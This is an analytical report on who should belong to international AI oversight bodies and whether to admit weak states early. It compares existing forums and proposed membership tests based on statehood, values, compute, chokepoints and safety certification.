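# Who Should Belong to International AI Oversight Bodies, and Whether to Admit Weak Actors Early

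## What does it mean to be a member, and who counts as weak?

International AI oversight bodies are the organisations, networks and forums through which governments, and sometimes companies, set rules for artificial intelligence, assess its risks or check that developers comply. Those that already exist are mostly forums and expert panels, while others, such as an agency with inspectors, are still proposals. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few companies in a few countries can build such systems, but their effects cross borders. Much of the case for international governance in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is that a state that regulates only its own developers is still exposed to accidents and misuse that begin elsewhere.

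The founders of an international AI oversight body have to decide who belongs and when to admit them. Timing is hardest to decide for weak actors, the states and companies that now have little ability to build frontier AI or to block others from building it. Some of them may be strong in ten years. Founders can admit them early, before they have the power to force their inclusion, or wait. Both decisions depend a good deal on what kind of seat is offered and how weakness is measured, and people often use "member" and "weak" loosely.

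### Five kinds of seat

The simplest kind of membership is full membership with a vote. In the United Nations General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India. The power of a vote depends on the decision rule. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question. Adding one small state changes little under majority voting, but under consensus every full member can block a decision, so existing members give up more with each admission.

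Many organisations therefore keep a wide membership and leave daily decisions to a small council. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, all members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a Board of Governors with 35 seats approves inspection agreements and decides whether to report a state that has broken its obligations. A state outside the Board is still a full member, but it has no vote when the Board takes up a contested case.

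An observer may attend, and usually speak, but has no vote. The Holy See holds this position in the General Assembly.

A signatory has put its name to a text, which may mean very little or a great deal. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, grew out of a nonbinding declaration. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories after its summit in June 2026. Those states have endorsed principles and gained a place in the meetings. By contrast, the agreement that 29 countries signed in July 2026 is meant to create an organisation, China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Participation can also be partial. More than 12 affiliate countries took part in the Pax Silica summit, and Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement. Taiwan makes most of the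 world's leading-edge chips, so its separate treatment presumably reflects its disputed diplomatic status rather than technological weakness.

The last group is parties that must live with rules they had no vote on. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, so it applies the European Union's single-market law, but it has no vote in the EU institutions that pass that law. Norway did consent to this arrangement by treaty. China is already in a harsher position on AI. Ho and colleagues point to the export controls with which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China. Chinese firms have to plan around those rules, which China had no part in writing.

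Arguments about whether to "include" a weak state can thus be about very different things. A vote in a body that decides by consensus gives the state a veto, while observer status places almost no burden on existing members. A state left out altogether may still be bound in practice by the body's rules.

### The task decides who has to be there

Ho and colleagues sort the possible jobs of an international AI body into functions and match them to four model institutions, each with precedents. Membership varies across the precedents because members must contribute different things depending on the job.

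A scientific assessment needs members whom readers will believe, and governments do not have to belong. When the United Nations (2026) released the first findings of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it said the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They come from every region and include researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, countries nowhere near training a frontier model. Coming from a weak country is not a disadvantage here, and a wide spread of members probably makes the findings more credible in capitals that would distrust an assessment written in Washington or Beijing. The panel does need information from strong actors. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members complain that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose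 to share. Developers can fix that by opening their records, without joining the panel.

There are reasons to keep standard-setting bodies small and reasons to make them broad. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, can often move faster because their members already largely agree. However, a standard does little good in places that never adopt it. Ho and colleagues add a commercial reason for breadth, which is that developers may refuse to export powerful systems to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. A state with no AI industry therefore has something to gain from adopting the common standard, and the developers gain a market. A small group may be enough to draft the standard, provided that a much larger group has some reason to accept it.

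Inspection depends more on who joins, because inspectors must be able to enter the places where frontier AI is made. By the UN panel's figures for AI supercomputers, a regime that every state except the United States and China joined would reach about 10% of the computing power counted, while a regime of only those two would reach about 90%. That is a strong argument for starting with the strongest states, though it weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, so dangerous capabilities that only two countries can produce now may later be within reach of many. They also expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, so the indispensable members are also the hardest to recruit.

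Joint development needs partners who can contribute money, chips, engineers or electricity. The usual models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. The UN panel thinks building AI now takes so many resources that countries may need to form coalitions to pool them, and a state that looks negligible alone might matter in such a pool. But every added partner also gains access to a technology with military uses, which is a reason to keep the list short. Ho and colleagues describe another design, a public-private partnership called a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose purpose would be to bring advanced AI to societies that lack it. Weak states, which could be marginal partners in a shared laboratory, would be the main beneficiaries of this body.

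Few real bodies have only one job. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility of a body with two mandates, like the IAEA, which both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. Such a body has to meet two membership needs, and one way to meet both is to combine a broad assembly with a small council.

### Weak in what?

A state's strength in AI has at least three parts, and they do not rise and fall together.

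The most visible part of a country's AI strength is its frontier models, meaning whether a company there can train a system close to the best in the world. The UN panel counts 59 notable models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China, and 13 in the rest of the world combined. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the rest of the world may be further behind than these figures suggest. The panel finds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

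Compute is the stock of specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. A country with a lot of it can host AI development even if its own firms build no notable AI systems.

A chokepoint is a supply that AI developers need and few actors control. The UN panel names three steps in the supply chain where a single firm has 80% or more of the world market: extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits (ASML, in the Netherlands), the manufacture of leading-edge chips (TSMC, in Taiwan), and the design of AI chips (Nvidia, in the United States). A state can use a chokepoint to block others from building AI, whereas it needs models and compute to build AI itself.

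The Netherlands shows how much the three can differ. It has no frontier developer and little compute by world standards, and a ranking by models would put it among the weak. Yet hardly anyone can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so a body trying to control or track the supply of AI chips would need the Dutch government's cooperation more than that of several larger economies.

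China has the opposite profile. It is second in the world in both models and compute, and its weakness is further up the supply chain. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, the main Chinese rival to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China is not a weak actor, but its firms' dependence on foreign suppliers affects what it can expect if it stays outside an agreement.

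The United Arab Emirates plans to host a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Epoch AI's list of AI clusters. The Emirati company G42 will build it, and several American companies will help operate it. Whether the campus makes the Emirates strong depends on who controls the machines. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi deals differ considerably in how much operational control the American side keeps and how much sovereignty the host retains.

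The term "weak actor" is most fairly applied to those who are weak on all three counts, which excludes the Netherlands and Taiwan but still covers most of the world. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power that advanced AI development requires. That would leave roughly 160 UN members with none.

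The three counts miss another shortage, which is expertise. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. It also cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from the major discussions on AI governance. A government can have a vote on a safety standard but no staff who can judge whether the standard is good. Giving a weak state a seat does not by itself fix this, so the value of early admission must depend partly on whether training and technical staff come with it.

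### What the compute shares measure

Compute is the easiest part of AI strength to quantify, and the UN panel's figures have become standard: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. The figures come from a dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The dataset is a sample, although UN News (2026) reported the first two figures as shares of the world's "top 500 AI supercomputers", which suggests a complete count.

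Pilz and colleagues counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one continuous campus, contained chips suited to AI work, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. They searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources, and found about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025. To calculate each country's share, they added some older machines and removed doubtful ones, leaving 470, then summed the manufacturers' advertised maximum speeds for their chips. The shares measure theoretical capacity as of about March 2025, by the country where the machines are located.

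They estimate that their dataset captures only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the split between countries is still broadly representative, which is plausible for the United States, where companies like to announce their largest projects, but less certain for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

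A newer estimate, made with a different method, gives similar figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to track chips and concluded that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. That leaves about 18% for other countries, nearly double their share in the older figures, though the two methods differ too much to read this as growth. The Chinese figure is also uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison, were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

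These figures don't show who uses the machines. Pilz and colleagues note that many of the systems they counted are open to customers elsewhere through cloud services, so a laboratory in Nairobi or Seoul may be renting capacity counted as American. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are American but also own data centres abroad, so an inspection body that admitted a country for the data centres on its soil might find that an American company controls them.

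## Who belongs to the AI bodies that exist now?

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred international bodies with some part in AI governance. The nine in the table are the most relevant to membership because they either include the states with the most computing power or have recruited widely.

| Body | How an actor gets in | Who is in | Who decides | Main absentees |
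|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN membership | All 193 UN member states | No separate decision | Taiwan |
| UN scientific panel | Appointment as an individual | 40 experts from all five UN regions | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | Governments and companies as such |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No written rule | Ten initial members | Existing members, informally | China, United Arab Emirates |
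| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Commitment to the OECD's AI principles | 44 states at their 2024 merger | Existing members | China, Russia, most of Africa |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 membership | Seven states and the EU | The G7 | China, India |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council membership, a part in the drafting, or an invitation | Signatories include the EU, Canada and Japan | For invited states, all existing parties | China, India, Russia |
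| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signing the founding agreement | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Absent from official summaries | United States, the rest of the G7, the EU |
| Pax Silica | Signing a nonbinding declaration | 24 signatories after June 2026 | United States, in practice | China |
| US-China dialogue | Agreement between the two | Two states | Both | Everyone else |

### The United Nations takes every state

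The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the simplest membership rule. Every UN member belongs, so a weak state needs nobody's approval to take part. The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues call it the first AI forum that brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society groups. The rule excludes Taiwan, which is a major chipmaker but not a UN member.

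A membership this wide affects the agenda. The organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Few of the governments have a frontier developer to regulate, which may explain why. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker, a White House science adviser, talked mainly about adoption and growth. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

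The Assembly set up the scientific panel in the same August 2025 resolution, but with a different membership rule. Experts apply or are nominated through an open call, the Secretary-General proposes 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their countries host about 90% of the computing power, according to the panel's own figures.

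The Assembly approved the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by a large majority. The United States strongly objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The appointments still went ahead because the Assembly decides by majority.

### How China got into Bletchley but not into the institute network

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and drew up the guest list. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections within his own party, including from his predecessor, Liz Truss. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with 27 other countries and the EU.

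China was invited to only part of the summit. On the second day, Sunak met leading AI companies and a smaller group that Britain considered like-minded, made up of ten countries and the EU, to discuss how governments might test new models. The same eleven agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China had never been in this group, so no vote was needed to exclude it from the network.

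The two tasks also differ in what members must share. A government can sign a declaration without revealing anything, but institutes that test models together may have to exchange methods for finding dangerous capabilities. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) point out that some evaluation results bear on national security, and that governments may not want to share them with every member. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government for such reasons, even though China is very important to frontier AI. As a compromise, they suggested admitting specific Chinese researchers or university centres with a lower status.

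When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, took part only through the EU. The network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. Adan and colleagues thought it was more a gathering of separate institutions than an institution itself.

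Kenya is an unusual member of the network. It had not signed the Seoul agreement on the network, it has no frontier developer, and Adan and colleagues record its addition without giving a reason. Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but so had Nigeria and Rwanda, so signing cannot explain why Kenya was chosen. Two plausible reasons are that the founders wanted an African member and that Kenya was unusually close to Washington in 2024, when President Biden received President Ruto for a state visit. Neither reason concerns Kenya's present strength in AI. If these were the reasons, Kenya was admitted early, but at little risk to the other members, because the network makes no binding decisions that Kenya could block.

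In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes technical work. If members took it literally, they would admit countries for their skill in testing models, which would favour a small state with good evaluators over a larger one without them.

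### Shared values as the condition of entry

The OECD invites a new member only if every existing member agrees. Adhering to its 2019 AI principles is easier. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have done so without becoming members, so they have no vote in the OECD's council.

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with mostly advanced economies as members. According to Guey and colleagues, its founders tied membership to human rights and shared democratic values. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and the combined body had 44 members: the 38 OECD states plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. A values test can therefore admit a state like Senegal, which is weak in models, compute and chokepoints, while excluding a strong state like China.

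The G7's Hiroshima process is much less open. Japan started it in 2023, while chairing the group, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Only the seven states and the EU negotiated the code. Japan later set up a Friends Group for governments that support it. They can take part in meetings, but the group came too late for them to influence the original wording. The process has also become less prominent. G7 ministers updated its reporting framework for companies in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to it in the leaders' texts at the Évian summit a month later.

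France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit in Évian as partner countries. The host chooses these guests for that year, much as Britain chose the guests for the Bletchley summit, and they have no right to be invited again.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a binding AI treaty. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. Council members may sign the treaty, as may the EU and the eleven outside states that helped draft it, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force, and only by an invitation that every existing party approves.

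The Council of Europe's AI convention gives weak states that were present at the drafting an advantage over stronger ones that were not. Peru can sign at any time, for example, but India would need unanimous consent to join. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists signatures from Andorra and Liechtenstein as well as Canada, Japan and the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026.

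### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

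That makes 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and had announced that China was the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The ministry counts the nine later signatories as founders too, so a government that hesitated in July lost no formal rank by waiting a few weeks.

The organisation's entry rule is less clear than its membership. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes an agreement open to states whatever their political system or values. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) covers the organisation's legal status, aims and headquarters. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement and that China is the depositary,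 the government that keeps the treaty and receives notices from the parties. None of these accounts gives the articles on admission and voting, so it is unclear who approves a new member, whether one member can block another, and whether Dominica's vote would count for as much as China's. The evidence for the organisation's openness is mainly what its founders have announced.

No G7 or EU state was among the 29 original signatories, as The Business Times' *Waico* points out. China invited the European Commission to join in the autumn of 2026, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. In November China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. Inviting a rival carries little risk if the rival is likely to refuse, but a founder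 that wanted a closed bloc would have little reason to invite one.

Practical help is part of the attraction for weak states. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. That is about 1,000 a year for all developing countries, so it can only begin to address the shortage of government expertise. At the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing in November 2026, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said that some other members liked the idea. Iran has no frontier developer, but it could put this proposal to other governments within four months of signing.

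UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At the conference the next day he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. His remark supports wide participation in general, but does not settle whether countries should meet in Shanghai or at the UN.

### Pax Silica and the US-China talks

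A state joins Pax Silica by signing its declaration, and the US State Department coordinates the group. The first signatories, in December 2025, were the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA (2026). Ten more partners joined in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

Some of these states are strong in chips or compute. Panama is weak in AI, but its ports and canal are important for shipping chips and minerals. The State Department plans to test a system for certifying the origin of such goods with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and Tanner and colleagues report that it would extend the system to other members if the trial works. States can therefore be useful to Pax Silica even if they would not appear in a ranking of AI models. The benefits they get in return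 depend partly on funding, and the department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each.

Membership has become layered. In November 2026 an inner group of the United States and nine partners (the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The Netherlands was not among them, even though it holds a chokepoint through ASML. It is unclear whether the Dutch declined or were not invited.

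China is not part of Pax Silica. Its foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, while the State Department has said the initiative does not aim to isolate any one country.

The United States and China do talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The channel was still not working in November.

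Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. A two-party forum can take up a subject this sensitive because only two governments need to agree. The other 191 UN members have no part in it and cannot easily hold either side to an unwritten promise.

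### What a comparison of fifteen entry rules found

Guey and colleagues tried to compare entry rules systematically in a draft of June 2026, a month before the Shanghai signing. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions to cover Western bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from the global South and Chinese initiatives. They then used public documents to classify each one by its entry rule. Four were open to all states, four required shared values, three were regional, three were clubs and one, the OECD principles, required capability.

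They then scored how strongly each founding text emphasised certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. All four bodies with a values test scored between −1.0 and −1.5. The World AI Cooperation Organization scored +2.0, as did a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. The UN dialogue and panel, which Guey and colleagues count as one case, scored 0. Of the fifteen cases, only the World AI Cooperation Organization and the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it combined universal membership with what they regard as a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that the organisation was designed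 for a position that no existing body held.

How empty that position was depends on the cutoff score. The formula adds three terms and subtracts two, so scores run from −2 to +3, and a text that fully stressed all five principles would score +1.0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all states, scored exactly that. The study treats it as balanced, but it could also count as a third text in the supposedly empty corner.

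The study also leaves out the ITU, which has universal membership and a mandate to narrow the digital divide, because it is a technical agency rather than a general rule-maker. That distinction looks weaker now. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

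Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth in Rio de Janeiro, so all are based in countries that later signed the agreement. They declare no competing interests. A more serious problem is that they coded the new organisation from its founding statements, while several of the bodies they compared it with had negotiated legal texts. Founders can promise openness before anyone has bargained over money or votes. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not tested whether other coders would reach the same scores. They published their data and three predictions, which makes the argument easier to check.

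The first prediction was that members would come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the signatures so far support this. The second was that the founders would impose no political or values test, which fits press accounts of the agreement. The third was that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI. At least two states out of 38, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both, which is a small overlap.

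Other memberships also overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Georgia has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Neither state is strong in AI, and neither has had to choose a side so far.

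## What tests for membership have been proposed?

Georgia and Kazakhstan could join bodies on both sides because those bodies have so far required little of them. A body that certified countries or withheld chips would have to be stricter about who qualifies. Ho and colleagues left much of the question of who should qualify open. Their four model institutions would have different participants, from governments in a risk commission to researchers in a joint safety project. They listed getting states to take part among the main problems for a standards organisation, and tentatively suggested that a share in the benefits of frontier AI could persuade states to join.

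Later proposals attach conditions to membership or its benefits. The six kinds of condition are being a sovereign state, sharing political values, having frontier capability, controlling a chokepoint, meeting safety standards, and being affected by the risks. Each condition selects members and also gives outsiders who want to join a reason to change. This incentive is strongest for weak actors, because strong ones usually qualify already.

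### Statehood and shared values

Under a statehood test, every UN member qualifies whatever its politics, technology or regulation, so the founders don't have to judge applicants. A state that ignores the body's rules also keeps its seat. If each state has one vote, small states' votes become worth courting, so the test probably rewards governments that trade their support for training places or data centres. The test also leaves out Taiwan, so a body limited to UN members would need a side arrangement like the one Pax Silica made.

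Founders who test for shared values want members who trust each other enough to agree quickly and exchange sensitive findings. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls for cross-border coalitions and shared public institutions that would also promote democratic values. The test admits most rich democracies and some weak ones, and it excludes China. It mostly rewards governments for endorsing principles, though in theory it also rewards political reform, because endorsing principles is far easier than changing how a government rules. China cannot qualify without changing its political system, and a country of its size can set up its own body if excluded, as China did in Shanghai.

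Values are also easy to confuse with alliances. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led public-private partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single state or by large technology companies. Agreements with adversaries are the last of five phases in his plan. A partnership of allies might well include the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy but belongs to the inner group of Pax Silica. Such a project rewards loyalty to Washington, whatever its founders write about values.

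### Frontier capability or compute

A capability test admits the actors who could cause the harm that the body exists to prevent. It suits agreements to halt an activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. Such a halt would achieve little if a state able to continue those advances stayed outside, whereas the absence of a state with no AI developers would barely matter at first.

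The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, gives the most detailed version of the test in its plan *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. The forum would sit under the G20, the group of large economies, and would agree on nonbinding rules that national regulators could adopt. It would deal with criminal and terrorist use of generative AI, with harms such as discrimination, and with AI that one state uses to interfere in another. SCSP wants China in the forum, arguing that even if the members became deadlocked, China's presence would make it harder for Beijing to rally other countries around different rules.

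Under SCSP's plan, the founding members would be the G20 countries and any other state, such as the United Arab Emirates, where a generative AI developer above a certain compute threshold has its headquarters. The aim is again to stop capable states from gathering others into a rival regime. States that cross the threshold later would also become full members, so weak states could join if they grew strong enough. Companies above the threshold would vote too, but states would hold twice as many votes in total.

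SCSP would divide the states' votes in proportion to the number of qualifying companies in each country, with a minimum of one vote per state. Suppose that twelve companies qualified, seven of them American, four Chinese and one Emirati. Leaving aside the European Union and the African Union, which also belong to the G20, the forum would have 20 states, and the count would run as follows:

7 (United States) + 4 (China) + 18 × 1 (everyone else) = 29

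The United States would have about 24% of the states' votes, China about 14%, and each of the others just over 3%. In this example, the Emirates would gain a seat by having one qualifying company. India has a seat anyway, so its first qualifying company would add nothing, but a second would double its vote. Because the formula counts companies, not their size, a government could gain a vote by splitting one large developer into two that both stayed above the threshold.

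Much depends on where the threshold lies, and SCSP gives no number. Its evidence for the Emirates is Falcon 40B, a model released there in May 2023. A common approximation for the computation used in training is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text). Falcon's developers used about a trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 40 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

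Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a training run. That is roughly 400 times the compute used to train Falcon 40B, so the model would not have earned the Emirates a seat under a threshold set there. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, so a threshold set at the level of the newest American model would also exclude China, the country the test most needs to include.

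One objection to a capability test is that it would give states a reason to build frontier AI, so a safety body would be rewarding the activity it worries about with influence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced a similar incentive by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967. For AI, the strength of the incentive depends on what a seat is worth. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and few governments would spend that for one vote in a forum that issues nonbinding standards. The incentive would be much stronger if membership brought access to chips, or for a country already close to meeting the test. Because SCSP looks at where a developer has its headquarters, a rich state could also try to attract a company instead of founding one.

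### Control of a chokepoint

A test based on chokepoints would admit the countries that hold them, because those countries can enforce rules by cutting off anyone who breaks them. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, points out that no country controls every input. American developers depend on Taiwan for factories, the Netherlands for lithography machines, South Korea for high-speed memory and Japan for specialty chemicals. The test would therefore admit several countries with no frontier developer. Belfield notes that each item on the control lists for nuclear equipment is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A body that controlled AI hardware would thus need fewer members than its nuclear counterpart, but each would be harder to do without.

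The chokepoint test rewards a country for keeping its monopoly and being willing to use it. A government might discourage its firms from licensing production abroad because a second supplier would reduce its influence. Countries that depend on the monopoly have an incentive to develop substitutes, which would end the chokepoint and any claim to a seat based on it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that within a year of the United States restricting chip exports to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The example shows that a blocked country can adapt, but not that it can catch up, since Huawei still makes only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia.

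Access to the models themselves may have become a chokepoint too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares Washington's power to cut off foreign users with China's control over magnets. It expects some countries to choose weaker domestic or open models rather than depend on the United States. Most weak states still cannot pass the test, though, because a country like Kenya cannot create a lithography industry to earn a vote.

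### Meeting a safety standard

Several proposals for strong bodies use a membership test that countries can pass by changing their own laws. The most detailed is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), whose twelve contributors include academics and two Microsoft employees. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries but leave the licensing and inspection of companies to national regulators, partly because frontier developers and their governments would fear foreign inspectors stealing secrets.

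Under the scheme, states would first agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian frontier AI. The organisation would check each country's regulation and certify those that met the standards. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. After some time, certification could also require countries to have these trade bans in national law. Sanctions are often weak because each government hopes the others will bear the cost of enforcing them. Under this rule, a government that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its own certificate, so states could escape enforcement only by acting together.

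Trager and colleagues distinguish certification from a seat on the governing board. Any state could be certified, but the organisation would be run by a board representing frontier states, non-frontier states, and technical and civil society groups. They argue that developing states could take part at low cost, especially if the organisation offered to monitor companies on their behalf. Such monitoring would help with the shortage of expertise that the UN panel found in most governments. It would not make states equal on the board, however, and a certified state without a seat would have to follow standards that others wrote.

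Belfield's scheme is similar but has a narrower penalty. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check national regulation of frontier AI and spread the technology's benefits. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. This threat would mainly affect countries that want to train large models. Belfield says his scenarios assume that AI progress will keep depending on ever more compute. If developers found ways to train strong models with few chips, losing access to chips would be a weaker punishment.

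Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December with an "AI stability organization" that governments could found through a summit declaration, without a treaty. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which names countries with weak controls on money laundering. Members would adopt public standards, such as a ban on releasing models that pose serious biological risks, compulsory tests by outside evaluators, and strict supervision of AI that develops its own successors. The organisation would certify the countries that complied and name those that did not. The Netherlands could then refuse to sell lithography machines to the named countries, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

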